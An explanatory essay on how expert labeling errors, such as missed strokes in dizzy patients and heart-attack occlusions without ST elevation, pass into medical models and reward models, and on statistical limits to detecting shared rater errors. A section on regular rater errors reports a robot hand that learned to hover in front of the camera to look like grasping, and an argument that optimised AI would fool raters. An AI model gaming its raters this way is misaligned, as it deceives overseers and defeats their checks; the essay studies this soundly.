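# Training labels that inherit experts' blind spots, and how to detect them

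## How experts' errors become training labels

Supervised learning is machine learning in which a model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. A developer collects X-rays with radiologists' diagnoses, or questions with the replies people liked best, and adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. In medicine, and in much chatbot training, the labels are the recorded decisions of human experts.

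A label stands for a target, which is the fact or quality the label is supposed to record, such as whether the patient has the disease or which of two replies is better. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, keep the two terms apart because labels come out of testing, coding and paperwork, and any errors made there end up in the label. The reference standard is whatever researchers treat as the truth when they score the finished model. Machine learning papers usually call it "ground truth", which implies more certainty. Often the reference standard is more labels from the same source. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, admit that researchers in their field, themselves included, have sometimes assumed the diagnoses in health records were accurate and built models to predict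 them.

Scattered labeling mistakes do limited harm. Mistakes do more harm when the experts all miss the same kind of patient. Their error then enters the data as the correct answer, the model learns it, and the model scores higher for repeating it on a test built from the same records. Medical researchers have documented such errors and found ways to expose them. AI systems that learn from human ratings can inherit errors in the same way, but it is much less clear which of the medical checks would work for these systems.

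### One diagnosis, from symptom to label

Dizziness accounts for roughly 3 to 4% of emergency department visits. Most of these patients have something fairly harmless, often in the inner ear, but a few are having a stroke in the posterior circulation, the arteries that supply the brainstem, the cerebellum and the back of the brain. The review *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026) reports that dizziness is the only symptom on arrival in 12 to 25% of such strokes.

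So somebody has to suspect a stroke, and the common screening checklist, FAST (face, arms, speech, time), leaves out dizziness and may miss about half of posterior strokes. Patients usually don't get a scan unless someone suspects a stroke. *Prevalence of Stroke and Diagnostic Performance of Emergency MRI* (2025) reports that only 35% of dizzy emergency patients get any brain imaging. Even when a doctor does suspect a stroke, the scan may be falsely reassuring. In dizzy patients, a plain CT scan, the usual choice, detects between 7 and 28.5% of strokes, while MRI detects about 80%.

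The patient, whose stroke the doctor missed, goes home with a diagnosis of inner ear trouble. Some time later a coder turns the notes into a diagnosis code, mainly for billing. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that for emergency patients the code may cover only the complaint they came in with. Years afterwards a research team pulls the records and counts everyone with a stroke code as a stroke and everyone else as a negative. Until this step, the doctor's error had left only a gap in the record, because nobody ordered a scan, but now the team labels the patient as not having had a stroke.

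In *AI on AI*, the neurologist Rastall follows the same patient and points out that the original error stays hidden unless the patient returns to the same hospital and a physician notices the connection and comments on it. A model trained on these records cannot tell a missed stroke from a correctly diagnosed ear disease. Rastall describes a "dataset ceiling effect", in which a model trained on ordinary records can match the present health system but never beat it. This is about right for the kinds of cases that doctors regularly miss, but too strong as a general rule, because a model can average away mistakes that follow no pattern.

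In selective testing, experts test only the people they suspect have a condition, and untested people are labeled healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) define this label formally in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Let y be 1 if the patient has the condition, and t be 1 if somebody ordered the test. The label equals y when t = 1, and 0 when t = 0. If the test is perfect, as they assume for simplicity, every wrong label marks a sick, untested patient as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis or hospital infections get their labels this way. Researchers include untested patients because tested patients are a small fraction of all patients, and a model trained on them alone might not apply to anyone else.

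Chang and colleagues also describe a loop. The model underestimates the risk of patients whom doctors tend not to test, doctors who follow the model test them even less, and the next set of records contains even fewer of their illnesses. They note that if two groups have the same characteristics and risks, testing one group less does not make the model rank its patients any less accurately than the other's. Ranking accuracy can differ between groups when their characteristics or risks differ, as they usually do. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, add that a model trained on diagnosis codes may learn to predict who gets diagnosed rather than who is ill, and may score well for doing so when evaluated on later diagnoses.

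It is hard to say how many strokes are missing from the labels. In *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pooled 21 studies of dizzy emergency patients and grouped them by how they identified strokes. Studies that relied on codes or discharge summaries alone found stroke in 2.4% of patients, those that followed patients up clinically found it in 5.5%, and those that gave everyone an MRI found it in 24%. The MRI figure comes from two studies with 210 patients in total, and small studies generally reported more stroke, so part of the difference may come from which patients and hospitals took part. Lin and colleagues advise against reading the figures as precise rates. Still, the figures rise in the order one would expect if strokes are lost at each step.

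### Blind spots and other faults in labels

A blind spot is an error that most experts make in the same direction on the same recognisable kind of case. Missed strokes in dizzy patients come close to this. In one group of 465 confirmed strokes that Seetge and Tarnutzer cite, doctors initially misdiagnosed 37% of posterior strokes, compared with 16% of strokes in the front of the brain. Dizziness as the main complaint raised the odds of a miss 14-fold compared with weakness or other motor symptoms. When dizziness was the only symptom, doctors initially missed about half of the strokes. These errors are concentrated in one recognisable kind of patient and all mistake a stroke for something harmless, but a miss rate of about half falls short of "most experts". The definition of a disease can produce a clearer case. If the accepted definition leaves out one form of the disease, as has happened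 with heart attacks, every doctor who applies it correctly misses the same patients.

A random label error, such as a typo or a tired doctor's misreading, is unrelated to the kind of case or to other people's mistakes. Collecting more opinions reduces these errors. Suppose five doctors each miss 20% of cases, independently of one another. A majority vote misses about 6%. If all five miss the same 20%, the vote also misses 20%, and adding fifty more doctors with the same training would not help. Their agreement can't reveal the error either, as the next section proves.

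Whether label errors are random or systematic affects what a model learns. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain that when label errors are completely random within a group of patients, a model may still learn the correct dividing line between ill and well, and may then be better than its test score suggests. Systematic errors are more serious because they move the line itself. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (2025) compared hospital records of diabetes in pregnancy with validated diagnoses and found that about 14% of true cases (564 of 3,952) were missing, while 771 recorded cases had no validated diagnosis. Correcting the training labels hardly changed the model, but correcting the test labels raised its measured precision. These results are consistent with mostly random errors, though the study did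 not set out to show this.

Two competent experts can disagree about the same case because the evidence is thin or because they interpret the question differently. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (2026) discusses whether a model should learn to identify depression from the patient's own report, the clinician's judgment, or only the cases where both agree. Each choice gives a different model. Anyone who collects both opinions can see this kind of disagreement, but comparing opinions doesn't reveal a blind spot the experts share, because they all gave the same answer.

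Labels can also record the wrong thing accurately. A widely used American program that picked patients for extra care predicted their future health costs and treated these as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients who were equally ill, so the program scored their need as lower. This error came from the choice of proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the target, and did not require any clinician to misjudge a patient. A developer can fix it by choosing a better proxy, but correcting a blind spot requires finding out the truth about patients whom the experts got wrong. The distinction between the two problems is not sharp. Adebamowo and colleagues count even a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease, and selective testing falls somewhere between a bad proxy and a blind spot.

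### Where expert judgment enters a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to turn it into an assistant. Developers train it to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a second model on them, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

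The first step uses demonstrations, which are full answers that experts write for the model to imitate. The expert's answer is the label, much as a diagnosis is. If the physicians who write the answers about dizziness never mention stroke, the model learns to leave it out.

Preference labels take less effort to produce. A rater reads a question and picks one of two candidate answers, and the label records that choice. Comparisons are popular because people give numerical scores inconsistently, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), the method goes back to a 2017 project that trained game-playing and robotic agents from human comparisons, and OpenAI applied it to large language models with InstructGPT in 2022.

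Nobody can rate every answer that a language model might give, so developers train a reward model, which predicts from the collected preference labels which answers raters will favour. It gives each answer a number r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the recorded choices. The reward model then scores answers no person has seen, based on their resemblance to answers that raters liked or disliked. This makes the model useful, but it also lets blind spots spread. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one on some kind of question,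 the reward model can carry that tendency to every similar question.

The last step can amplify the raters' errors. If raters pick the wrong answer 80 times in 100, the formula gives that answer a reward about 1.4 higher than the right one. The language model is then trained to earn reward, and it earns more by always giving the wrong answer than by matching the raters' 80%. Only a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. If the two answers began equally likely, the best solution gives the wrong answer 94% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.5, and practically always with a weight of 0.1.

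A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by experts, that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. In the simple version described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the grader scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), each of 402 prompts came with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated. Experts can also be less directly involved. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from reference answers that stood in for expert knowledge. An error in the reference answer can then pass into the rubric and from there into the reward. Omissions are harder to spot than errors. If the experts did not think of a consideration, the rubric has no criterion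 for it, and an answer earns no credit for including it.

Newer training also uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as math or coding problems. Expert judgment plays a smaller part there, mostly in the answer key or tests the program uses.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them are ill. The doctors recognise 60. Every doctor misses the other 40, who share an unusual form of the disease, and the records list those 40 as healthy. The records are otherwise correct. A developer trains three models and scores them against the records.

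| Model | Ill patients found | Accuracy against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 60 of 100 | 100% | 96% |
| Also finds 30 of the missed 40 | 90 of 100 | 97% | 99% |
| Finds everyone who is ill | 100 of 100 | 96% | 100% |

The model that copies the labels has a perfect score but misses 40 sick people. The second model finds 30 of them, but its score drops to 97% because the records list these patients as healthy, so each one counts as a false alarm. A flawless model, which finds all 40, scores lowest. The developer sees only the third column, so would reasonably pick the first model.

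If the same number of misses fell at random among the 100 ill patients, a model could not learn them, because no unusual form of the disease would connect them. About 60% of ill patients of any type would still be labeled "ill", so a model that predicts the more common label would call all 100 ill, provided their symptoms set them apart from the healthy. It would score 96% against the labels despite being right every time. That score is too low, but no model that works from symptoms can be expected to beat it, so the developer would still pick the right model. When the misses come from a blind spot, a model that repeats them scores higher than one that is always right.

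Training and testing on the same records therefore hides the error, because the model learns it and the test then counts it as correct. Holding back some patients for the test, the normal precaution, does not help, because those patients saw the same doctors. Petersen and colleagues state that the fault is undetectable when the test labels contain the same systematic errors, and *TRIAGE* (2026), on the assessment of clinical AI, warns that a model may look accurate because it reproduces historical bias. The same problem arises when a developer checks a reward model against fresh comparisons from the same pool of raters, because the check marks the model wrong wherever it rightly favours an answer that those raters undervalue.

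Having new experts judge a model's output only partly solves the problem. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026) describes models trained to imitate clinicians. Other clinicians judged the models' recommendations without knowing their source and rated them about as highly as real clinicians' decisions. The paper does not treat this as proof of correct diagnosis, because the models may have inherited the profession's failure to diagnose conditions that patients do have. It names delirium, heart failure and depression as conditions that clinicians commonly miss in older people, and the clinicians who judged the recommendations may well miss them too.

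## What theory shows about finding shared errors from labels alone

A developer who doubts one expert's labels can ask more experts. A short calculation shows how much this helps, given how often the experts make the same mistakes.

### Why extra raters stop helping

Suppose n raters score the same set of answers, and each score is the true quality plus an error. Let every rater's error have variance s², the average squared distance of the error from its own mean. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

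variance of the average error = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each rater's error has variance s² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the average of n raters' errors has variance s²r + s²(1 − r)/n. Adding raters shrinks only the second term. The first comes from the shared error and stays the same however many raters there are. The average of m independent raters' errors would have variance s²/m, so n correlated raters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3, which is about the limit.

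The variance also leaves out any error that is the same on every case. If all the raters score every answer too high by an amount b, the panel's average squared error is b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n), and adding raters does not reduce b². A blind spot acts as a constant error within one kind of case, but across all cases it appears as correlation between the raters' errors. In the earlier clinic example, where every doctor missed the same 40 patients, the correlation is 1 and a panel of any size is no more accurate than one doctor.

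Researchers have measured r for AI models that judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently.

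Kohli estimates that panels of people do better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But the reference standard for these questions was the majority answer of 100 people, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct, and the human estimate can't reflect it.

More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared ten judges built from small open models with three leading models from different companies. The ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were together worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent judges.

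Effective votes measure how independent the judges are, so a panel can have more of them and still be less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models had 3.83 effective votes and was 91.5% accurate by majority vote, while the three leading models were 93.3% accurate. A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when only some judges share an error, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

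Both studies needed the right answers to calculate r. Without an answer key, a developer can observe only how often raters agree, and raters can agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have tried to estimate observers' accuracy from how much they agree. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked on patient records for which the true answers were unknown. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority answer for each patient. It scores each observer against these answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the observers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

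The simplest version, with three yes-or-no tests, makes the logic visible. Let p be the share of patients who are ill. For each test, let J be its chance of a positive result in an ill patient minus its chance of one in a healthy patient, so that a useless test has J = 0 and a perfect one has J = 1. If the tests err independently, the covariance between the results of tests 1 and 2 is

c₁₂ = p(1 − p)J₁J₂

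and the other two pairs give matching equations. Multiplying two of the covariances and dividing by the third leaves p(1 − p)J₁², which depends on test 1 alone. The pattern of three-way agreement then supplies p. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the full formulas, and warn that these "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails.

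The assumption is conditional independence. Among patients who are ill, a rater must be no more or less likely to be wrong when another rater is wrong, and the same must hold among the healthy. A blind spot breaks this condition because the raters who share it miss the same patients.

Suppose three doctors from the clinic label the 1,000 patients. They agree on every patient, so the method estimates that they never err and that 6% of patients are ill, when the true figure is 10%. Now add a laboratory test that correctly detects all 100 ill patients and so disagrees with the doctors about 40 of them. The method still rates the doctors as perfect and estimates that the test gives false alarms for 40 of 940 healthy people, or 4.3%. It therefore ranks the only accurate source as the worst, and no check of statistical fit would reveal the error, because these estimates fit the data exactly.

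Medical statisticians call these methods latent class models, because they treat the true state as a hidden (latent) class. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, collects cases in which researchers could compare the models' estimates with a better reference standard. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated a false-positive rate of 12.9% for the first test, but the rate measured against the reference standard was 40.1%. The model underestimated both the false-positive and false-negative rates for all three tests.

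Spencer also describes a survey that asked 954 graduates, in three different wordings, about failing grades at university. Among those who had received one, according to the registrar, 26.2% did not admit it when asked the first question, while the model had estimated 2.1%. People who forgot or hid a failing grade presumably did so under more than one wording, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate. Spencer builds on an older proof to explain the general tendency. Under fairly wide conditions, these models in effect define the hidden class in the way that makes the raters' errors as small as possible.

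An obvious fix is to allow for dependence between tests. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes models that do this with extra terms or with hidden traits that affect several tests at once. The user must choose the form of dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity (the share of ill people a test detects), specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and prevalence. With only a few tests, the usual comparisons of model fit may not identify the right choice. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review for researchers studying the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that even ten tests are typically too few to distinguish two common forms of dependence.

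Latent class models are still useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That advantage comes from errors the tests do not share, so in the clinic, where the doctors share all their errors, both approaches give the same wrong answer.

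The same difficulty affects AI judges. Weighted majority voting is the best possible rule under conditional independence, but *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) calls that condition implausible for language models, which share training text, architectures and prompt templates. Kohli applied the Dawid and Skene method to the nine judges. The method got 70.7% of the main set of questions right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, and did slightly better than the vote on another set.

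*CARE* (2026) models hidden influences on the judges' scores besides quality. This can help if an influence affects some judges more than others, as a taste for long answers might. But an influence that affects every judge in the same proportion as quality does would look just like quality.

### Why labels cannot reveal what all raters share

No cleverer method could remove this difficulty, because it lies in the labels themselves. Write rater j's label for case x as f(x) + e_j(x), where f is the truth and e_j is that rater's error. Now choose any function h. It can be zero on most cases and large on one kind of case. Suppose the truth were really f(x) + h(x), and each rater's error were e_j(x) − h(x). The label would be

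(f(x) + h(x)) + (e_j(x) − h(x)) = f(x) + e_j(x)

which is what it was before. The change leaves every label from every rater as it was. It therefore leaves unchanged anything that a developer could calculate from the labels, including agreement rates and the predictions of any model trained on them. A procedure that uses only labels must reach the same conclusion about the truth in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one. Collecting a million more labels doesn't help, because h cancels on each of them.

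Suppose every doctor diagnosed ear disease in a certain group of dizzy patients. The records would be the same whether the doctors were right or these patients all had strokes that every doctor missed. In the second case, h is 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else.

Subtracting rater k's label for case x from rater j's leaves e_j(x) − e_k(x), the difference between their errors. The truth cancels out, and so does any error the two raters share, so disagreement between raters can never reveal their shared errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that this holds even for a developer who has unlimited unlabeled cases and can train any number of models on the raters' labels.

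The proof allows any h, so a developer who knows something about the truth can partly get around it by restricting h. For example, if a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those choices is wrong, provided that "better" has a consistent order. Dawid and Skene's independence assumption also restricts h, but it does so by assuming that the raters share no errors, which is the point in doubt.

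With yes-or-no labels, h can only switch a true answer from one value to the other, so the argument changes slightly. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider a panel of language models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. They prove that the panel's labels are compatible with every prevalence from 0 to 100%, because if the labels had the same distribution among true cases as among false ones, any mixture of the two would produce the labels observed. Requiring true cases to receive at least as many positive labels as false ones doesn't help, because equal numbers meet that requirement.

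Information from outside the panel does help. Suppose a separate check has established that the raters recognise at least a share a of true cases and clear at least a share b of the others. If they label a share w of all cases positive, Chen and colleagues prove that the true prevalence p must satisfy

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ w/a

In the clinic, w is 6%. If a separate check showed that the doctors recognise at least half of ill patients and clear at least 99% of healthy ones, p would have to be between 5.1% and 12%, a range that includes the true value of 10%.

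Diagnosis codes are weaker evidence than a panel of labels because they record only positives, and a missing code does not show that the patient was healthy. The chance of being recorded is the chance of being ill multiplied by the chance that a doctor records the illness. Records of positives alone cannot separate these two chances. A recorded rate of 6% could mean that 6% of patients have the disease and doctors record every case, or that 10% have it and doctors record 60% of cases. If every recorded case is real, b equals 1 and the bounds become w ≤ p ≤ w/a, where a still has to come from outside the records.

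A model trained on such records learns the product of a patient's risk of illness and the chance that the illness is recorded. If every ill patient had the same chance of being recorded, the model could still rank patients correctly by risk, though all its estimates would be too low. With a blind spot, ill patients of one kind are much less likely to be recorded than the rest, so the model ranks them too low.

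### What a student inherits

A label error does harm only if the model learns it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which a later section covers, a capable student becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor that labeled its data. Li and Cai ask which supervisors a student should learn from when several are available.

They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and their student is a linear model, such as a final layer trained on top of a fixed network. A student of this sort can represent some patterns and not others. In the simplest case, training splits a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it drops. A student with no information about the time of day cannot learn a doctor's habit of missing more cases at night. The student's total error is

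A + the inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels.

Suppose A is 2 and the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of components of size 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than its supervisors' error, while a student that can represent only the larger one has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse. The supervisors' accuracy is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which will happen.

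The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best teacher, because a less accurate one can do better if the student drops most of its error. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

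Under the formula, a student that could represent every pattern would have A = 0 and would inherit its supervisors' entire error. Large language models can represent a great many patterns, so the limits on what they can represent may remove little of the error. The proofs do not cover ordinary training of these models, where knowledge from earlier training may also bring the student closer to the truth.

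Li and Cai also construct two worlds that call for opposite decisions but that a developer cannot tell apart without true answers. Each case has three unrelated features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal chance. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v. The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

| Average squared error | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −(½u + v) |
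|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The features, labels and trained students are identical in the two worlds. A developer who has only supervisor 1 should use its labels directly in the first world, because training a student on them increases the error. In the second world the developer should train the student, which reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25. Any rule that doesn't use true answers, even a randomised one, will make the wrong decision at least half the time in one of the worlds. A poor choice of weights adds less error here. Equal weights give the student an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the best weights.

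### What anchors add

An anchor is an example whose true answer the developer knows without relying on the experts being examined. For dizzy patients, giving everyone an MRI scan, whatever the doctor suspects, would come close to providing anchors. An anchor establishes the true answer for its own case, so h is no longer free there.

The number of anchors needed depends on how much the labels leave unresolved. Li and Cai prove that when a developer uses anchors to weight the supervisors, the extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to d/N, where N is the number of anchors and d is the number of independent differences among the candidate students that other information has not resolved. With five supervisors, d is at most 4, however large the student is. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the extra error rose almost exactly in proportion to d.

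Deciding whether training helps can require more anchors, because a developer may want an answer for many mixtures of labels. In the simulations, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough for 2 to 256 such questions if the questions were duplicates. If the questions were unrelated, the number of anchors needed rose from 175 to 749.

These results assume that the anchors are a random sample, and a random sample can miss a rare kind of case. If a blind spot affects one case in 1,000, 500 random anchors have a 61% chance of including no affected cases. Li and Cai show that more unlabeled data cannot make up for this.

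Reweighting the supervisors also does not change an error that they all make in full, because the weights must add up to one. Anchors can reveal such an error, but removing it takes corrected labels or a different source of supervision.

Researchers who started from different problems recommend using some cases with trusted labels. *Latent Class Analysis* suggests a partial gold standard, which means establishing the true disease status of some patients. Hossain and colleagues advise using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

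### Regular errors and label noise

People who agree that raters make mistakes disagree about how much those mistakes matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, gives raters' errors as one reason. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, by Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, discusses a passage in which he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, a model that predicts ratings well must also predict the errors, and an AI system trained hard on the model's scores will produce answers that fool people.

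In a 2017 project that trained robotic agents from human comparisons, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who rated it.

The usual objection is that neural networks tolerate huge amounts of label noise. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, and the correct label brings the right digit up to about three. The right digit is still the most common label for images of each digit, so the network learns it with enough examples.

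The objection is correct about random label errors but not about a blind spot. If most labelers read a seven with a crossbar as a four, a network trained on their labels will learn to do the same, even if the labelers get every other digit right. The right answer has to be the most common label *within each kind of case that the model can tell apart*. Even when very few labels are wrong overall, most of the labels for one kind of case can be wrong.

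Yudkowsky is right about regular errors of this sort, but only when most raters make them. If 40% of raters fall for the same trick, the right answer still wins most comparisons, and the training described earlier pushes the model towards that answer because it exaggerates the majority's choice. If 60% fall for it, the training pushes the model towards the trick instead.

Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should cause a catastrophe, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong. Wentworth replies that small errors would be tolerable, but that a reward model has to be roughly right everywhere, and in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want. Whether this reply holds depends on how wrong the ratings become in unfamiliar situations and how hard the AI system is optimised, and results about labels don't establish either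 of these.

They also leave open which rule a model will learn. On cases that raters judge correctly, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a rater would give" fit the labels equally well. The two rules give different answers only in the blind spot, where the labels favour the rater's answer. A model that has already learned a lot about the subject might still end up closer to the truth, especially if the blind spot is a small part of its training data.

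## Case records: diseases that doctors missed in the same way

Researchers can check doctors' heart attack diagnoses against independent evidence, because cardiologists X-ray the coronary arteries of many patients, sometimes a day or more after another doctor has made the diagnosis. These comparisons have revealed a large group of patients with blocked arteries whom doctors routinely treat as less urgent. They have also started an ongoing dispute among heart specialists.

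### Blocked arteries without the ECG sign

The coronary arteries carry blood to the heart muscle. In a heart attack, part of that muscle dies, often because a clot has narrowed or blocked an artery. A complete or nearly complete blockage, called an occlusion, is the most urgent kind of blockage because the muscle beyond it keeps dying until blood flows again. A cardiologist finds the blockage with an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries taken after injecting dye. To restore the flow, the cardiologist threads a thin tube into the artery and opens it with a balloon or a stent.

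Hospitals can't give everyone with chest pain an emergency angiogram, so doctors choose patients by their ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If the ST segment, a short stretch just after the main spike of each heartbeat, is raised by about a millimetre or more in two neighbouring views of the heart, the diagnosis is STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction), and guidelines call for opening the artery within two hours. If a blood test shows heart damage but the ECG lacks the rise, the diagnosis is "non-STEMI", and the angiogram can usually wait up to a day.

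Frick, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion myocardial infarction*, trace today's criterion to a 1994 analysis of nine trials in which clot-dissolving drugs helped patients with ST elevation. None of the trials used that criterion to enrol patients, and there were no angiograms to show whose arteries were blocked. Doctors still came to treat ST elevation as equivalent to an occlusion.

The names of the two diagnoses make the resulting errors hard to see.

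| ECG | Artery blocked | Artery not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ST elevation | STEMI, correct | False alarm, and doctors change the diagnosis |
| No ST elevation | Non-STEMI, and the diagnosis stays | Non-STEMI, correct |

When doctors diagnose a "non-STEMI" in a patient with a blocked artery, they have missed the blockage. But the label is literally true because the patient has no ST elevation, so nobody has a reason to correct it when the angiogram shows the blockage. Frick and colleagues call this the "no false negative paradox".

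In *Missing occlusions* (2023), McLaren, El-Baba and colleagues reviewed the charts of all 382 patients admitted through two academic emergency departments over a year with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and threatened heart attacks). They found that 141 had an occlusion, and that doctors had admitted only 40.4% of the 141 as STEMI. Those patients reached the catheter laboratory after a median of 103 minutes, while the rest waited a median of 1,712 minutes, or more than 28 hours.

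The discharge diagnoses corrected false alarms but not missed occlusions. The 13.9% of STEMIs that turned out to be false alarms were given a different diagnosis, but 32% of the non-STEMI patients had an occlusion and still went home with "non-STEMI" on their records. If a research team later used those records as training labels, the data would look clean, but nearly a third of the patients labeled non-STEMI would have had the emergency that the model was supposed to find.

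In individual cases, the label can follow the doctors' actions more closely than the state of the artery. McLaren (2024), in a teaching blog for emergency physicians, describes a patient with a 99% blockage whose ECGs never met the criterion, but the doctors activated the catheter laboratory and the discharge diagnosis was "STEMI". Another patient had a completely blocked artery, waited six hours and had a discharge diagnosis of "NSTEMI". Anyone who checked the criterion against these labels would count a miss for the first patient but not for the one with the completely blocked artery.

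Frick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only three studies checking the criterion against angiograms. Its pooled sensitivity was 43.6%, so it missed more than half of the occlusions. More researchers have counted occlusions among non-STEMI patients. One meta-analysis of 40,777 patients found a completely blocked artery in 25.5%, and those patients had a 67% higher risk of death than the rest. Another, of 60,898 patients, found little or no flow through the artery in 34%.

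The more recent *Impact of guidelines-directed very-high-risk criteria* (Milzi, Landi and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat lower figure from a reanalysis of MATRIX, a large European trial programme. Of 2,979 patients who had no ST elevation and whose arteries doctors had opened, 592 (19.9%) had an occlusion. The analyses differ in their definitions and patients, but even the lowest figure is about one in five.

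### The dispute over a new definition

In 2018 two American emergency physicians, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, proposed sorting heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked, whatever the ECG looks like. They called the urgent kind, in which it is blocked, occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). The people who campaign for this definition also produced much of the evidence for it. McLaren and Frick, who wrote an editorial with Smith and Meyers, call the change a "revolution". McLaren's study was a chart review, in which researchers decide from old records who had an occlusion. A reviewer who expects missed occlusions may find more of them.

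A study of 808 patients has the same weakness to a greater degree. *Accuracy of OMI ECG findings versus STEMI criteria* (Meyers, Bracey and colleagues, 2021) compared the criterion with an expert, Smith, who looked for a longer list of ECG signs. The criterion detected 41% of occlusions and Smith detected 86%, with only slightly more false alarms. Meyers, whom Smith had trained, detected 80% in a smaller group. Neither knew the patients' outcomes when reading the ECGs, but both had helped to invent the method being tested, so ordinary emergency doctors may not do as well.

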